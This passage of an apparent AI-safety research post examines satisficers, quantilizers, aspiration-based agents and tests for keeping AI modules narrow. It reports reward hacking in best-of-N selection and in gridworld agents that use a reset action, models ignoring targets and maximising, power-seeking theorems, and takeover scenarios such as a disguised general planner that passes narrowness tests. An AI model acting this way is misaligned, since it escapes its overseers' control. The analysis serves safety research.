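Before the toss, Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong added the example to his post.

A third commenter objected that the example switches between two definitions. If Sally is content as soon as her situation offers an expected nine paperclips, she is content before the toss and has no reason to rewrite herself. If her utility is capped at nine, she doesn't distinguish nine paperclips from ten, and both policies are worth 8.5 to her. The argument works only if Sally applies the threshold afresh at every step and predicts that she will do so. Such a program is possible, but people also use "satisficer" to mean other things.

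Sally also needs a target above 8.5 and no higher than nine to have a reason to change. If her target is 8.5 or less, she meets it by staying as she is, and if it is above nine, she would refuse the first prize anyway and do exactly what a maximiser does.

Sally could also avoid the problem by choosing a whole strategy before the show and sticking to it. "Refuse the nine" is a strategy with an expected value of nine, so she would pick it without any rewriting. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. But another commenter pointed out that it would still differ from a maximiser whenever several strategies met the target, because it could choose among them by some other rule.

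### Almost anything is acceptable

The definition leaves out that other rule. In March 2015, Armstrong wrote that the real problem with satisficers was their undefined behaviour, rather than any tendency to become maximisers. Nobody has specified what counts as the "minimum required" that people imagine a satisficer does to reach its goal.

His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5. In one minute it will be able to press a button that makes a paperclip, which will be enough to meet that threshold. Before then, it could turn itself into a program that only presses buttons. It could become a maximiser of its own utility function, or of almost any other function v, since in general either a maximiser of v or a maximiser of −v will press the button. It could also send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. A satisficer might carry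 out any of these plans, since they all meet the threshold.

This argument seems better to me than the one from 2011, because it doesn't depend on a special case or on the agent wanting to change. It also applies to modules. If a parser only has to be 95% accurate, a simple parser and a disguised general intelligence can both pass. Which one the designer delivers depends on how it searches for designs, and a search that tries small programs first would give a very different result from one that starts with copies of the designer. Any preference for modest plans has to come from somewhere other than the threshold. Six days later, Armstrong proposed a limited satisficer in an attempt to specify some of those preferences.

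### Satisficing and power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that weakens the argument that a satisficer is safer on average than a maximiser because it can choose from many ordinary plans. Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple, so going right leads to two possible outcomes and going left to only one.

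Suppose the agent assigns utilities of 0, 5 and 10 to the three outcomes in some order. It accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and chooses at random among the acceptable ones. Each of the six possible orders is a different goal.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Acceptable outcomes | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | cherry, apple | 1 |
| 0, 10, 5 | cherry, apple | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | ghost, apple | ½ |
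| 5, 10, 0 | ghost, cherry | ½ |
| 10, 0, 5 | ghost, apple | ½ |
| 10, 5, 0 | ghost, cherry | ½ |

Averaged over the six goals, the agent goes right two thirds of the time. A maximiser has the same average, because it goes right for the four goals in which a fruit has the highest utility. Changing the threshold doesn't change the satisficer's average as long as at least one outcome is acceptable, because the three outcomes are equally likely when averaged over the six goals, and two of them lie to the right. If the right-hand route led to a thousand outcomes instead of two, the average would be 1,000/1,001.

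Turner and Tadepalli explain this by saying that the agent is retargetable, which means that changing its goal can steer it to different outcomes. If a goal makes the agent favour the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives a new goal that favours the right-hand route, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. More generally, suppose that for each goal that favours the smaller set of outcomes, n separate swaps produce goals that favour the larger set, and that no two swaps ever produce the same goal. Then at least n times as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Tied goals count towards neither total. In the table, two goals favour the right, four are tied and none favours the left.

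The result covers every procedure that chooses only by the expected utility of the available outcomes, if the larger set of outcomes contains n rearranged copies of the smaller one. This includes satisficers, maximisers and even agents that minimise utility. The result is relevant to power because an agent that stays active and has more resources can usually reach more outcomes.

The two-thirds figure is not the probability that a real satisficer will seek power, because it treats all rearrangements of a goal alike, whereas designers choose goals for particular reasons. It also assumes that the agent can bring about whichever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this by contrasting driving to a randomly chosen destination with randomly turning the steering wheel. The philosopher David Thorstad examines how much such theorems contribute to the case for existential risk from AI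 in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, whose title indicates his doubts.

For a module, the more useful part of the result may be its account of when an agent is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an older learning algorithm that explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. No change to the rewards for collecting items could make it go elsewhere. They expect Go-Explore, which explores better, to be much easier to retarget, and they speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If so, a weak module is hard to redirect because it is weak. Giving a strong module a satisficing goal doesn't make it similarly hard to redirect.

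### Adding an upper limit

One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suggested setting an upper bound on the expected number of paperclips as well as a lower one. The agent would get a utility of 1 if the expected number was between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximiser would push the number far above 11, so this agent has a reason not to become one.

The repair works against that particular change but little else. The gamble on 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which is inside the range. A plan to take over the world and then make exactly ten paperclips is also inside the range. The agent could also become a maximiser of something else, as long as the new agent made about ten paperclips along the way. And because the agent still chooses by expected utility alone, Turner and Tadepalli's result still applies. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that accepts only utilities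 between 3 and 7 always picks the outcome worth 5, and for four of the six goals that outcome is a fruit.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule for choosing among acceptable actions. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution that assigns a probability to every action, such as the probability that a person would take it in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks an action at random from that part. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The agent favours actions with higher expected utility but stays close to those that are ordinary under the base distribution.

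The rule comes with a guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes D(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1. If every action has some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

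*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the following numbers to illustrate a different point. A text generator has three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but an imperfect scorer rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximiser always picks the third output because it has the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of the base distribution, ranked by score. That tenth contains all 0.02 of the third output's probability and 0.08 of the first's, so the quantilizer picks the third output with probability 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 and the first with probability 0.8.

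| q | Chance of output 1 | Chance of output 2 | Chance of output 3 | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base distribution) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

A moderate q does better than either copying the base distribution or maximising the score, but the best value depends on how common the bad output is, which the designer may not know.

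Quantilizers also partly address the worry that satisficers will turn into maximisers. Handing control to a maximiser may be an excellent way to meet a threshold, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if that action is very unlikely under the base distribution.

The guarantee gets weaker when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose a person would do something catastrophic once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do it once in 100,000. Over 100,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe would then be about 10% for the person and about 63% for the quantilizer. If the harm requires ten particular steps in a row, and the agent quantilizes each step separately, the whole sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that their behavior depends on the base distribution.

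Carey also found that the guarantee is useful if the scorer can badly overrate an action but can't underrate one by more than a known amount. If it can badly underrate actions but can overrate them by only a limited amount, either copying the base distribution or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only copying gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. The maximisers exploited the rewards and did badly at the real aims, and the quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the leaning robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

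In best-of-N selection, a common method for current models, a model produces N candidates and a scorer picks the best. No candidate can become more than N times as likely as it was without selection, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines this method in models that control robots, where it can select actions that the scorer has overrated. A softer version sometimes picks candidates with slightly lower scores. With 75 candidates, its better settings were about eight or nine percentage points above the unsteered model, which completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. Very soft selection lost most of the gain, and no single setting was best for every kind of scoring error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that optimising less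 hard doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal.

One advantage of quantilizers is that the limit they place on a module can survive a change of goal, unlike an impact penalty in the goal. Suppose a quantilizing parser's base distribution consists of outputs from existing simple parsers. If someone gave the parser a new goal, it would still mostly produce outputs that those simple parsers might have produced. This parser also falls outside the version of Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers, which assumes that all options have the same base probability.

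But someone with access to the program could replace the base distribution or lower q. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer picks the best action that has any probability under the base distribution. If almost every action has at least a tiny probability, lowering q alone produces something close to an ordinary maximiser.

### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several colleagues have tried to design agents that do not maximise anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that must bring the expected values of several quantities to a set target, called an aspiration. Exceeding the target is no better than meeting it.

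In the version with one quantity, the agent first works out the lowest and highest expected total it could get after each action. It then picks one action that can give a total at or below the target and one that can give a total at or above it, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target. After each step, it sets a new target for the situation it has reached, so that the overall average still equals the original target.

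In one of the group's examples, an agent shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the target is an average of four apples. The agent can walk and then buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3, which gives 3 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 4. Or it can take public transport and buy two packs if it arrives in time, which also gives 6 × 2/3 = 4 but leaves it with no apples a third of the time.

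Both plans meet the target exactly, so the agent can choose between them by another criterion, such as which gives steadier results or changes the world less. A maximiser usually lacks this freedom, because only one plan, or very few, will be best. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets its aspirations and suggest using the remaining freedom for safety criteria.

These criteria matter because the target alone allows some terrible plans. If the target is a pre-industrial global temperature, an agent could meet it on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The group recognises this and designs its algorithm to prefer intermediate actions. In effect, it accepts Armstrong's point about undefined behaviour and tries to specify that behaviour with explicit rules. The proof that the agent meets its target doesn't show whether those rules are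 good enough.

An aspiration-based agent is also easy to repurpose. The one-quantity version finds the highest total it could reach by calculating what a maximiser would achieve. Anyone can turn the agent into a maximiser by setting the target to that total, without changing the rest of the program. The group prefers a fixed decision rule that is separate from the model of the world, which makes the agent easier to check but also makes the rule easier to replace.

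Heitzig and Potham (2025) later explored a different kind of goal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They propose agents that softly maximise a measure of people's power to pursue their own goals, and suggest that this might be safer than maximising a utility function directly.

### Tests of bounded goals

Recent experiments show that a bounded goal doesn't reliably produce restrained or useful behaviour. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in small gridworlds where they had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each agent was rewarded for finishing and for relieving three simulated needs that grew over time. The needs started at 0.5 each, so their total strength, measured as the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. An agent could never collect more than 0.75 from relieving them in one attempt.

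Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset the needs to zero. In the main task, only 2 of 80 training runs with this action learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action and 20 of 20 without it. These results suggest that limiting a reward does not make cheating pointless.

The reward didn't favour this result. An agent that failed the task could get at most 0.75, while Metoyer found solutions worth at least 1.46 in every layout he checked at the growth rates where he had trained agents with the reset action. The best plans used the action once or twice and then finished the task, but the learning algorithm didn't find them, and the agents' choices stayed close to random. In one configuration, a penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3 of 20. The experiment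 shows that the best policy for a bounded reward may be a poor guide to what training produces. These agents were harmless because they never became competent, so the experiment doesn't show that a capable agent with a bounded reward would be dangerous.

Language models can fail in the opposite direction. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested them on simple tasks with biological and economic themes, including some that required keeping a quantity near a target. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that in various scenarios the models ignored such targets and defaulted to maximising without limit. They argue that the models weren't just losing track of the context, because the failures systematically resembled those of runaway optimisers. A model told to keep a quantity near a target may therefore still try to maximise it.

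*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that steers a language model's answers while the model generates them. SITAlign maximises one main objective, such as helpfulness, and requires the other criteria only to reach acceptable thresholds, so it is a constrained maximiser. The paper leaves open whether the method reduces the over-optimisation of imperfect rewards.

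## Requiring that a module be of little use to agents with other goals

A threshold on its own permits almost any plan, so Armstrong tried to describe an acceptable satisficer by its value to other agents. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, he lists conditions on a satisficer S(u), several of which involve a maximiser M(v) with a different goal. He wants the conditions involving M(v) to hold for many v, and the maximisers can be imaginary.

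- Changing S(u) into S(v) is worth little to M(v).
- Trading with S(u), so that each agent does something for the other's goal, is also worth little to M(v).
- M(v) would learn little about the future from knowing whether S(u) exists.
- The existence of S(u) hardly changes the expected value of v.
- S(u) gives little effective help to M(u), a maximiser of its own goal.
- S(u) puts up little effective resistance to M(−u), which wants u to be as low as possible.
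- S(u) doesn't make large changes to the world for small gains in u.

An agent with a fixed threshold would fail the condition about M(−u). As a commenter pointed out, if M(−u) made the threshold hard to reach, the agent would use everything it had to stop M(−u). Armstrong replied that designers of satisficers usually consider how hard the goal is before choosing a threshold, and that he wanted to automate this choice too. An agent that set out to make ten paperclips would then settle for fewer if an opponent made them harder to make.

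Another commenter suggests achieving similar restraint through the order in which the agent considers plans. An agent meant to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains very early in its search, and launching a satellite to block the sun much later. Destroying the sun would come so late that the agent would almost certainly have stopped searching by then.

Only the first condition directly limits what someone could build from S(u). A general intelligence could meet the other six by restricting its own behavior. Armstrong's disguised parser, for example, could do nothing but parse sentences, refusing every trade and helping nobody.

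Armstrong also had to combine the scores for many different maximisers. He worried that a few extreme cases would dominate an average, and suggested a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the lowest values. For the value of converting S(u), this seems backwards. If the conversion is worth nothing to nine maximisers and 100 to a tenth, the average is 10 and the minimum is 0, but the tenth still has a strong reason to convert S(u). A soft maximum would give most weight to that maximiser. A soft minimum makes more sense when low scores are the bad ones, as in the procedure Armstrong proposed next.

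### One agent proposes and another may veto

Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) uses two maximisers to produce a satisficer. The proposer, M(u−v), acts to make u high and v low. It can affect the world only by designing a satisficer S(), which has a blank slot for a goal. It has not yet been told what u and v are, but it has been told that u has an upper limit that is easy to approach.

The judge is M(εu+v), where ε is a small number, so its goal gives most of the weight to v and a little to u. It reads the proposer's reasoning and decides only whether S(u) may exist. It decides as though someone will later release it to pursue v, so it has reason to veto any design that would use up resources it might need.

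Suppose S(u) would change the expected values of u and v by Δu and Δv. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Creating a satisficer* worked out that the proposer gains only if Δu > Δv, and the judge accepts only if εΔu > −Δv. These inequalities would still allow v to rise almost as much as u. The limit is tighter because the proposer does not know v, and Armstrong would make each v and its opposite −v equally likely.

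Suppose ε = 0.01, u can't exceed 1, and the proposer is considering two designs. The modest one would change v by 0.005 and the drastic one by 50, but the proposer can't tell in which direction.

| Design | Δu | Δv | Judge's decision | Proposer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.9 | +0.005 | accept | 0.895 |
| Modest | 0.9 | −0.005 | accept | 0.905 |
| Drastic | 1 | +50 | accept | −49 |
| Drastic | 1 | −50 | veto | 0 |

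The proposer gains 0.9 on average from the modest design and loses 24.5 on average from the drastic one. The judge blocks the drastic design when it would lower v, so it goes ahead only when it would raise v, and the proposer then loses. More generally, the proposer gains less than half of Δu on average from any design that the judge would veto half the time. Such a design can beat the modest one only if it raises u more than twice as much, which is impossible here because u cannot exceed 1.

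If u had no limit, the drastic design might raise it by 1,000. The proposer would then gain 950 half the time, or 475 on average, so it would choose the drastic design. Armstrong gives essentially this reason for limiting u. Without a limit, the proposer might build something like a maximiser of u and count on the judge to accept it because it was also good for v.

The limit also has to be easy to reach. In a comment on Armstrong's index of ideas, a reader contrasted a satisficer whose goal is to make 100 paperclips with one whose goal is that there be no more than 100 cases of malaria. The first can use a factory and stop, but the second might turn all matter into space probes to search for undiscovered cases.

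Much also depends on ε and the scale of each v. One commenter asked whether the judge would let S(u) kill everyone to make more paperclips if v stood for the value of human lives. It would if εΔu exceeded the loss in v. Utility functions have no natural unit, so dividing a v by 10,000 leaves the same preferences but turns a change of 50 into 0.005, which the judge in the example would accept. The designer therefore has to choose a scale for every v.

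The design would also block some good deeds. A commenter imagined a mail-delivery robot that could save blind pedestrians from a truck. If v happens to measure harm to pedestrians, the judge wants more harm and may veto a robot that prevents too much of it. Armstrong answered that a randomly chosen v is probably nasty, as is −v, so he didn't want an agent that strongly increased either.

### Taylor's objections

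Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, doubted that the design would protect human values, because the collection of possible v might contain nothing close to them. If no v in the collection refers to minds, S(u) might be able to lobotomise everyone without changing the expected value of any v.

Armstrong replied that killing or lobotomising people would have a large effect on almost every v. People would resist a maximiser of v, so if S(u) did this to them, the judge could pursue v much more easily after its release. The proposer wants v to be low, so it would avoid giving the judge that help.

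This reply works only if people could put up serious resistance. Suppose v runs from 0 to 1, and the judge would overcome all human opposition with probability 0.9999. Removing the humans would then raise the expected value of v by at most 0.0001, and the proposer would accept that increase in return for any larger gain in u. The more powerful the judge expects to be, the less humanity's survival affects the value of v it expects.

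Taylor's other objection was that S(u) could leave every expected value unchanged and still destroy almost everything people value. Suppose v is the share of the Earth's land covered by forest, and its expected value without S(u) is 0.3. S(u) could give control of the world to a maximiser of v with probability 0.3 and to a maximiser of −v with probability 0.7. The expected share would still be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, but the land would end up either entirely forested or without any forest. If both successors also gave u a little weight, they could pursue u as well.

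With many goals, S(u) would have to match all the expectations at once. Taylor suggested that it could do this by adjusting the probabilities and sometimes including agents that maximise a weighted mixture of goals. A geometric argument supports this. If there are n goals, each possible future is a point in n dimensions, and any average of such points is also an average of at most n + 1 extreme points. If the number of possible futures is finite, each extreme point is the best future for some weighted mixture of the goals or their opposites. So if the future without S(u) is among those S(u) could bring about, a lottery over n + 1 successors can reproduce all the expectations. Taylor concluded that an agent with a goal far from human values would probably take over the world.

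Armstrong did not answer this objection in the thread, but one of his conditions partly addresses it. M(v) was supposed to learn little about the future from knowing whether S(u) exists, and a lottery over control of the world would make that knowledge extremely informative. However, the judge's veto depends only on expected values, so the procedure doesn't enforce this condition.

A simpler formula suggested by another commenter has the same gap. The agent would choose the policy with the highest value of

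E[u] − (E[v] − v₀)²,

where E means the expected value and v₀ is the expected value of v if the agent does nothing. The forest lottery leaves E[v] equal to v₀, so it has no penalty. If the penalty were the expected squared change, E[(v − v₀)²], the lottery would cost 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. But this version would also charge the agent for uncertainty about forests that has nothing to do with it, so the designer would have to subtract the uncertainty that was there already.

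Taylor also proposed an arrangement in which a proposer knows u and two judges, M(εu+v) and M(εu−v), can each veto its proposals. Armstrong thought this would be similar to giving a veto to a resource-gathering agent. In *Resource gathering and precorriged agents*, he describes such an agent as one that will later find out whether its goal is v or −v, with equal probability. Until then, it is indifferent to v but tries to gain as much power as possible for when it finds out.

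Taylor replied with the example of a satisficer that would raise v by one and do nothing else. M(εu−v) would veto it, but the resource gatherer would be indifferent, since the expected gain and loss cancel out. She was right that the two judges are stricter. But the resource gatherer may be the better judge of a module, because a parser's small effects on staples or forests matter little, while a planner useful for any goal matters a lot. Armstrong had already suggested in *Detecting agents and subagents* that we could find powerful agents by asking which bits of the world a resource gatherer would most like to flip. He added that the resource gatherer should never single out a good satisficer this way.

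Armstrong later wrote in his index that he had "big doubts" about the approach in *Creating a satisficer*, but gave no reason. *Unoptimised vs antioptimised*, a post from April 2015, explains why he found such designs hard. The designer has to add a pressure against optimising the universe, not just remove the pressure to optimise it. This added pressure has to work against every way of optimising, including those unrelated to u.

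### From little use to no general intelligence

*Intelligence modules* came less than two weeks after the satisficer design. The unstated argument behind its claim about general intelligence was probably something like this:

1. Suppose that a module contains a general planner and a goal that somebody can replace.
2. M(v) could replace the goal with v and gain a capable ally.
3. The change would therefore be worth a lot to M(v).
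4. But a module passes only if the change is worth little to M(v), for many different v.
5. So a module that passes has no general planner with a replaceable goal, and it cannot become a general intelligence.

The argument is strongest against the disguised parser. A general planner is useful for almost any goal, so a test with many different goals v should detect it, while a grammar table would be of little use for most of them. The parser's modest behavior also doesn't affect the result, because M(v) depends on what the parser could do with a different goal.

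The test can fail because a capable ally is worth a lot only to an agent that doesn't already have one. Suppose M(v) is itself a general intelligence running on a thousand computers. Converting the parser would give it the use of one more computer. But it could also take that computer and run another copy of itself there, so the parser's program might add nothing. The test would then pass both the disguised parser and the grammar table.

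A weaker M(v) would gain much more from a converted parser. If M(v) were a simple program that could carry out plans but not make them, nearly everything it could achieve would depend on the converted parser. But such a program probably couldn't work out how to convert it. A useful test therefore needs an agent that is clever enough to find the right change but values the result as though no other general planner were available. These are odd requirements for a single agent, but a designer could separate them by having a strong AI search for changes and then estimating what each would be worth to a weak one.

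The proposer and the judge don't solve this problem, because the judge expects to be free and powerful. A disguised parser that used little electricity and never left its job would neither help nor hinder the judge much, so the judge would have little reason to veto it. The proposer has some reason to make S(u) hard to take over, since it doesn't want the judge to gain an ally, but that reason is weak if the ally would be of little help. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) lists the design among low-impact agents and fairly describes it as an attempt to do well on u with little impact on many other v. This description concerns the satisficer's conduct rather than its abilities.

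Openly available general models create the same difficulty in practice. Anyone can now download language models that handle a wide range of tasks and give them a new goal by typing an instruction. Someone who has such a model gains from the disguised parser only to the extent that the parser is more capable, cheaper or easier to redirect. The same parser that would have been very valuable in 2015 might therefore be worth very little today.

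Regulators might reasonably care about this difference, because releasing a module does less harm if everyone already has something as good. But it also means that a module can be of little use without being narrow. A module can meet the requirement either because it is narrow or because general intelligences are already common, and only the first reason is relevant to what the module could become.

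A well-guarded general module could also pass. Suppose a converted parser would be worth 100 to M(v), but the parser runs on a sealed chip, and M(v) would have to use resources worth 99 to break it open. The net value of conversion is then 1, the same as for a grammar table that would be worth 1 after conversion and takes no resources to convert. The guard is useful while it lasts, but the chip's owner may be able to remove it without using any resources, and a thief might later find an easier way to break it.

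The argument also assumes that a general intelligence has a replaceable goal. Some may not, because what the system wants may be mixed up with everything it knows. M(v) might then find the module very hard to convert, and the module would pass the test even though it was already a general intelligence. The test detects something closer to retargetability, which is how easily a new goal steers a system to different outcomes.

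Armstrong's condition refers only to the change from S(u) to S(v), so it doesn't cover retraining the module or combining it with others unless the designer adds those cases.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. If M(v) has no other general planner, can find the changes that matter, and faces no guard, then a module that passes doesn't contain a general planner with an easily replaced goal. This would rule out the disguised parser, but it is much weaker than the claim that the module "cannot become" a general intelligence.

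### Counting the bits that a module saves

Two of Armstrong's remedies for modules depend less on what M(v) already owns. The distance requirement is that a module be far from programs with other capabilities, and the seed requirement is that it be a poor starting point for an AI with the opposite goal. Armstrong didn't define either precisely. The formulas below are a natural way to make them exact, but they are not his.

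They use Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of information that *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object and then halts. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For most random strings, no program is much shorter than the string itself. K(x) is the complexity of x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input.

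Let G be the shortest program that counts as a general intelligence at some chosen level of ability, and let m be the module's program. The module's distance from generality is K(G|m), the number of bits someone would have to add to m to get G. This distance can exceed K(G) by at most a small constant, because someone can always ignore the module and write G from scratch. If K(G) is a million bits, no module can meet a requirement that the distance be two million.

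The module's own contribution is therefore

K(G) − K(G|m).

This is the number of bits that m saves. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) uses the same expression for the information that one object contains about another. For a fixed G, the two requirements are the same condition, because the distance K(G|m) is large exactly when the saving is small.

The second term of the formula should instead be the smallest number of bits needed to turn m into a general program, whether or not that program is G. A disguised parser might contain a general program that is longer than G and quite different from it. Turning that parser into G could take almost a million bits, even though giving it a new goal would take only a couple of hundred.

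Suppose G is 1,000,000 bits long and a goal takes 200 bits to write down. The disguised parser consists of a 3,000,000-bit general planner and a 200-bit slot for its goal. To repurpose it, somebody has to supply a new goal and say where the slot is. Pointing to one place among three million takes about 22 bits, so the total is about 220 bits. The other parser is a 5,000,000-bit grammar table with some search routines. Suppose a general intelligence could use the routines, which would save 10,000 bits, but has no need for the table.

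| Starting point | Bits needed for a general AI with a new goal | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,200 | 0 |
| Grammar parser | 990,200 | 10,000 |
| Disguised parser | about 220 | about 999,980 |

These sizes are invented, but the gap between the two parsers doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The grammar parser is the larger program and is also thousands of times further from being a general AI with a new goal.

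Armstrong's version, which lets the opposing AI flip a certain number of bits, is easier to picture but also easier to cheat. Two random 200-bit goals differ in about 100 places, so a limit of 50 flips would usually prevent the opposing AI from installing the goal it wants. The designer of the disguised parser could make this harder still by storing the goal 101 times and having the parser follow the majority. Changing one bit of the goal would then take 51 flips, and changing 100 bits would take 5,100. The parser would look far more secure when measured in flips, but anybody who could run a short program on it could still repurpose it, because a program that writes the new goal 101 times is hardly longer than one that writes it once.

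The direction of measurement also matters, because only the information needed to get from the module to a general intelligence is relevant. Armstrong writes of modules being distant from each other, which suggests a distance that is the same in both directions. *Information Distance* (2010) studies such a measure, the least information sufficient to generate either of two objects from the other. It is roughly the larger of the amounts needed in each direction, so a designer could inflate it with junk. Adding five million random bits to the disguised parser would mean that getting from G to the parser took five million more bits, but changing the parser's goal would take no more than before.

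*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) defines an asymmetric distance between learning tasks, because it can be easier to learn one task from the solution to another than the reverse. Under such a measure, a general intelligence could be very close to a parser while the parser was far from a general intelligence.

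The seed requirement is also much harder for some modules to meet. A general intelligence needs to estimate probabilities and model the world, so modules that do these well would probably save many bits in building one. A strict limit might admit the grammar parser but exclude the modules that do most of the reasoning. Loosening the limit would admit them, but it might also admit something that is already most of a general intelligence.

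### What the count leaves out

Nobody can carry out this test exactly, because no program can calculate K for every string. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that a program can find shorter and shorter descriptions of an object, but that in general nobody can tell whether the latest one is close to the shortest. The test can therefore show that a module fails, but not that it passes. The parser fails if somebody finds a 220-bit change that makes it a general planner, but if they search for a year and find nothing, a short change may still exist.

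The chapter also describes a practical substitute, which is to compress with an ordinary program such as gzip and count the bits in the output. But to compress G with the module's help, a tester would first need a copy of G, or at least of some other general intelligence. Small differences wouldn't mean much either, since changing the programming language can change K by up to a constant. That constant could easily exceed a 220-bit edit, although probably not a saving of a million bits.

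Counting bits also ignores how much computation a program needs. A program could generate all possible programs in order of length, run each for a limited time on a test of general intelligence, and print the first one that passes. It would need to contain little more than the test and the time limit. If those fit into 20,000 bits, then K(G) can't be much more than 20,000, however complicated a general intelligence looks. By this measure, every module is fairly close to being general, even though no computer could finish the search.

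Encryption shows the same problem in reverse. If a disguised parser's planner is encrypted with a 256-bit key, the key adds at most about 256 bits to the distance, so by that measure the parser is almost unprotected. But a thief without the key might have to try an astronomical number of possibilities, so in practice the encryption might protect the planner for a very long time.

Training creates the largest gap. Suppose a developer spends a hundred million dollars training a network on public data, using a million-bit program that contains everything else needed to repeat the process. Anyone with the data could reproduce the network's weights by running that program, so having the weights saves them at most about a million bits, even if the weights fill a trillion bits on a disk. A thief, however, would care about avoiding the hundred-million-dollar training cost.

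*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure, as distinct from random information, that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This fits trained modules better, because a model may be able to reuse such structure on unfamiliar tasks. But epiplexity doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. For example, a module could contain a lot of structure about grammar but none that would help anyone build a planner.

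Training may fail to move a network from one task to another even when the distance between them is small. Achille and colleagues show that their distance is a lower bound on the difficulty of moving a deep network between tasks, and give examples of tasks that are close together but not reachable from each other by training. The actual difficulty also depends on the training method and the path it takes, so measuring it requires experiments that retrain real networks.

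A designer could replace the bits with money and ask how much cheaper a general AI becomes for someone who has the module. If it costs $100 million from scratch and $1,000 from the disguised parser, the parser saves $99,999,000. This would include computing, data and labour, and it would give the guarded parser credit for its guard. It would also bring back the problem of what else is available. Let w stand for everything that anyone can download. The module's contribution is then

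K(G|w) − K(G|w, m),

with the same repair as before, so that each term refers to the cheapest general program to reach. If w includes a general model at the chosen level of ability, the first term is already close to zero. No module can save much, so every module meets the seed requirement. But the distance from any module to a general intelligence is also close to zero, because whoever has the module can download the model too, so every module fails the distance requirement.

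The tester could tell the grammar parser from the disguised one only by defining w as a world in which nobody had released such models. Armstrong was willing to use imaginary worlds like this, and the test would still show which parser was narrower. But in the actual world, a thief who found only a grammar table could download a general model instead.

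## Does making a module short and simple make it narrow?

Armstrong's demand for short modules goes back to Drexler, whose procedure shrinks an AI, controls what the smaller AI then learns, shrinks it again for one subject, and resets it after every task. The first shrinking produces a general learner, so any narrowness has to come from the later steps.

### Drexler's procedure

Drexler assumes an AI that can rewrite other AIs to improve them. People choose what counts as an improvement. They could ask for a more capable AI, but he has them ask for a shorter one that still passes a set of tests:

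Improve(initial AI, copy of the initial AI, shortest program that passes) → distilled AI.

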